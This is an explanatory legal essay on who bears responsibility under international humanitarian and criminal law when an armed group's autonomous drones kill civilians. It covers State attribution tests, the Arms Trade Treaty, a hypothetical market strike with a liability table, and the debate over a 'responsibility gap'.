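A State may be responsible for a group's strikes as if they were its own, or for its decision to help the group. The International Court of Justice separated these issues in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court held that even a decisive role in supplying the contras, selecting their targets and planning their operations would not by itself make their violations attributable to the United States. For that, the United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which the violations took place.

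In 1999 the appeal judges in the Tadić case preferred a looser test, under which a State's overall control of an organized group was enough. The International Court of Justice kept its stricter test in 2007, so an assessor of State responsibility should normally start with the stricter test.

Under the stricter test, delivering a hundred autonomous drones to an armed group is clearly not enough to attribute the group's strikes to the State that supplied them. Loading the drones with a standard target profile probably isn't either. The result could change if the State's engineers connected to the drones before each mission and set the targets, area and duration. The State would then be making decisions in the specific operations that led to the strikes, and the local crew might do little more than carry the drones to a field. An assessor should therefore establish who had access to the drones'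 mission settings, as well as who paid for the drones.

A State with less control than this can still be responsible for its own conduct. The Court found that by arming and training the contras, the United States had violated the prohibitions on the use of force and on intervention. It also found that the United States had encouraged violations of IHL by producing a manual that advised the contras to "neutralize" certain officials. A supplier that shipped drones with instructions for using them against villages would face a similar finding.

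The general rule on assistance, Article 16 of the International Law Commission's rules, does not cover help to an armed group, because it makes a State responsible only for knowingly helping another State to break international law. Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires States to "ensure respect" for them, partly fills this gap. On a broad reading, which some States dispute, it obliges a supplier to take reasonable steps to prevent violations. Bo and colleagues explain that what is reasonable depends on the gravity of the violation, the means available and the supplier's influence over those responsible. A State has a great deal of influence over an armed group if it delivers new batteries for the group's weapons every month.

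Article 6(3) of the Arms Trade Treaty bans a State from transferring weapons that it knows the recipient would use for attacks directed against civilians. Even when Article 6 does not bar an export, Article 7 requires the State to refuse it if the risk of a serious violation of IHL remains overriding after the State has considered ways to reduce it. Reports that drones the State supplied last year struck three markets would be important evidence under both articles. The State cannot avoid these articles by giving the drones away, since a commentary cited in Kwik's *Mitigating the Risk of Autonomous Weapon Misuse by Insurgent Groups* argues that "transfer" must include gifts.

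Article 7 is the more useful of the two when an armed group is careless, because it concerns risk and does not require knowledge of a planned crime. But the treaty binds only its parties, which do not include Russia, Iran or the United States. Small disposable drones may not fit the categories it covers, such as combat aircraft and missiles. It almost certainly does not cover the cheap computer that turns an ordinary drone into an autonomous weapon.

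### A market that opens in the third hour

Suppose a crew launches a drone over a crossroads at 06:00 and sets it to spend six hours searching for army trucks. The drone cannot tell them from traders' trucks of the same make. At 08:30, a market opens beside the crossroads. At 09:15, the drone dives on a trader's truck and kills four people, although the crew meant to hit soldiers.

Who could face a plausible criminal charge or be found to have broken IHL depends on whether the opening was foreseeable, whether anyone in the group learned of it in time, and whether the crew could recall the drone.

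| Foreseeable at launch? | Did anyone learn of it? | Could the crew recall the drone? | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The crew and whoever ordered the flight, for launching; anyone who knew and left the drone in the air; the group |
| Yes | Yes | No | The crew and whoever ordered the flight, for launching; the group, also for any failure to warn the market |
| Yes | No | Yes | The crew and whoever ordered the flight, for launching; the group, also for failing to watch |
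| Yes | No | No | The crew and whoever ordered the flight, for launching; the group |
| No | Yes | Yes | Anyone who knew and left the drone in the air, though the criminal charge is disputed; the group |
| No | Yes | No | The group, if it could have warned the market and did not |
| No | No | Yes | The group, if it could feasibly have watched the crossroads |
| No | No | No | Probably nobody |

In the four rows where the market's opening was foreseeable, the group was at fault from 06:00. That is not enough to convict the crew, because a crew that should have thought of the market but did not was only negligent. If its members bought vegetables there every Thursday and launched on a Thursday, a judge could easily find that they knew. Whoever ordered the flight can be convicted on the same conditions. A commander who did not order it can be liable under Article 28 if the crew committed a crime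 that the commander should have prevented, or if the commander learns of the crime after 09:15 and does nothing about it.

An assessor has to check whether the crew could have foreseen civilian trucks at the crossroads, not just the particular event that brought them there. Suppose a flood had moved the market from its normal day. Nobody could have predicted that, but over six hours civilians in trucks were likely to turn up for some other reason, and the drone would have attacked them too. The rows that begin with "No" apply only if the crew had good grounds to expect no civilian trucks at all, for instance because the road had been closed for months.

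News of the market helps only if it reaches somebody who can act on it. If a lookout calls the crew at 08:35, the crew has forty minutes to bring the drone back. If the lookout instead tells a supply officer who forgets to pass it on, nobody may be guilty of a crime, but the group has failed to take a precaution it could have taken.

The case in the fifth row is the hardest for criminal law. The crew launched the drone lawfully, then learned that civilians had arrived and watched it circle for forty minutes without recalling it. Morally this is as bad as many deliberate attacks, but Bo and colleagues report that lawyers still dispute whether failing to suspend an unlawful attack counts as committing a war crime. Some national laws punish this failure. The States that drafted the Rome Statute rejected a general rule on omissions because they could not agree on its terms.

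Timing is also a problem. In the ICRC's view, the attack began when the crew activated the drone, and at that moment the crew had no guilty knowledge. A prosecutor could answer that a six-hour flight is one continuing attack, which the crew goes on directing for as long as it can stop it. The argument is reasonable, but no settled case law supports it. A simple design choice would avoid the problem. If the drone needed someone to renew its permission to search every thirty minutes, the crew would have had to act at 09:00, after the market opened, by pressing a button.

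When recall is impossible, the crew can't be guilty of failing to recall the drone, but its decision to launch is harder to defend. The crew knew it could not stop the drone, yet chose to let it operate for six hours. If the crew had set a ten-minute timer, the drone would have harmed no one at the market.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons could leave no one who could fairly be blamed. He reasoned that if the weapon's behaviour is truly its own, the programmer did not choose it, the commander could not control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. In March 2026 the chair of the UN expert group told Reuters that some diplomats want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps, while Russia and the United States, among others, consider existing law sufficient, according to ThePrint.

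The usual view is that whoever chose to release the weapon is responsible for what it does, even if its behaviour is unpredictable, just as someone who lets a tiger loose in a village is to blame for what the tiger does. Bo and colleagues add that if a weapon's design prevents its users from foreseeing its effects, one should also ask whether they could lawfully field it at all.

Releasing a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit violates IHL, so an assessor can usually find that the group broke the law without deciding which person made the drone choose a particular target. This only partly resolves criminal responsibility, because releasing an uncontrollable weapon is not itself a crime under the Rome Statute. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant intentionally directed an attack against civilians, and a person who releases such a weapon may only have been reckless.

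This gap in responsibility predates autonomous weapons. A mortar crew that fires blindly towards a town, hoping to hit the barracks, may escape conviction at the International Criminal Court because it was reckless but did not intend to hit civilians. Autonomous weapons make the problem more common because they let people launch many attacks while knowing little about each one. States could close most of the gap by making reckless attacks on civilians an international crime, and the law would not need to mention autonomy.

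Some deaths would still be nobody's fault. If a crew tested its drone properly, limited the flight and watched the road, and the software then failed in a way nobody could have predicted, no one deserves punishment. The same is true when a carefully aimed shell has a hidden defect. The victims' families may still deserve compensation, which a State can pay without admitting guilt. An armed group may have neither the money nor a court that could order payment, so its victims are less likely to be compensated.

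Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), which the campaign delivered to the UN expert group, says that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This overstates the law, since people can be guilty of giving control away. The claim is more convincing as a point about evidence. A crew that controls its drones leaves traces of its decisions, such as flight limits, recall commands and digital logs, which Bo and colleagues think could make some investigations easier than they would be with ordinary weapons. If a drone records nothing and destroys itself, a guilty person may go free for lack of evidence.

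Responsibility is also harder to assign when many people contribute to a strike and each reasonably relies on the others. This problem is more likely to arise in large armies than in small rebel groups. If five people built the drones, wrote the target profile and chose the road themselves, none of them can blame a distant engineer or a procurement office.
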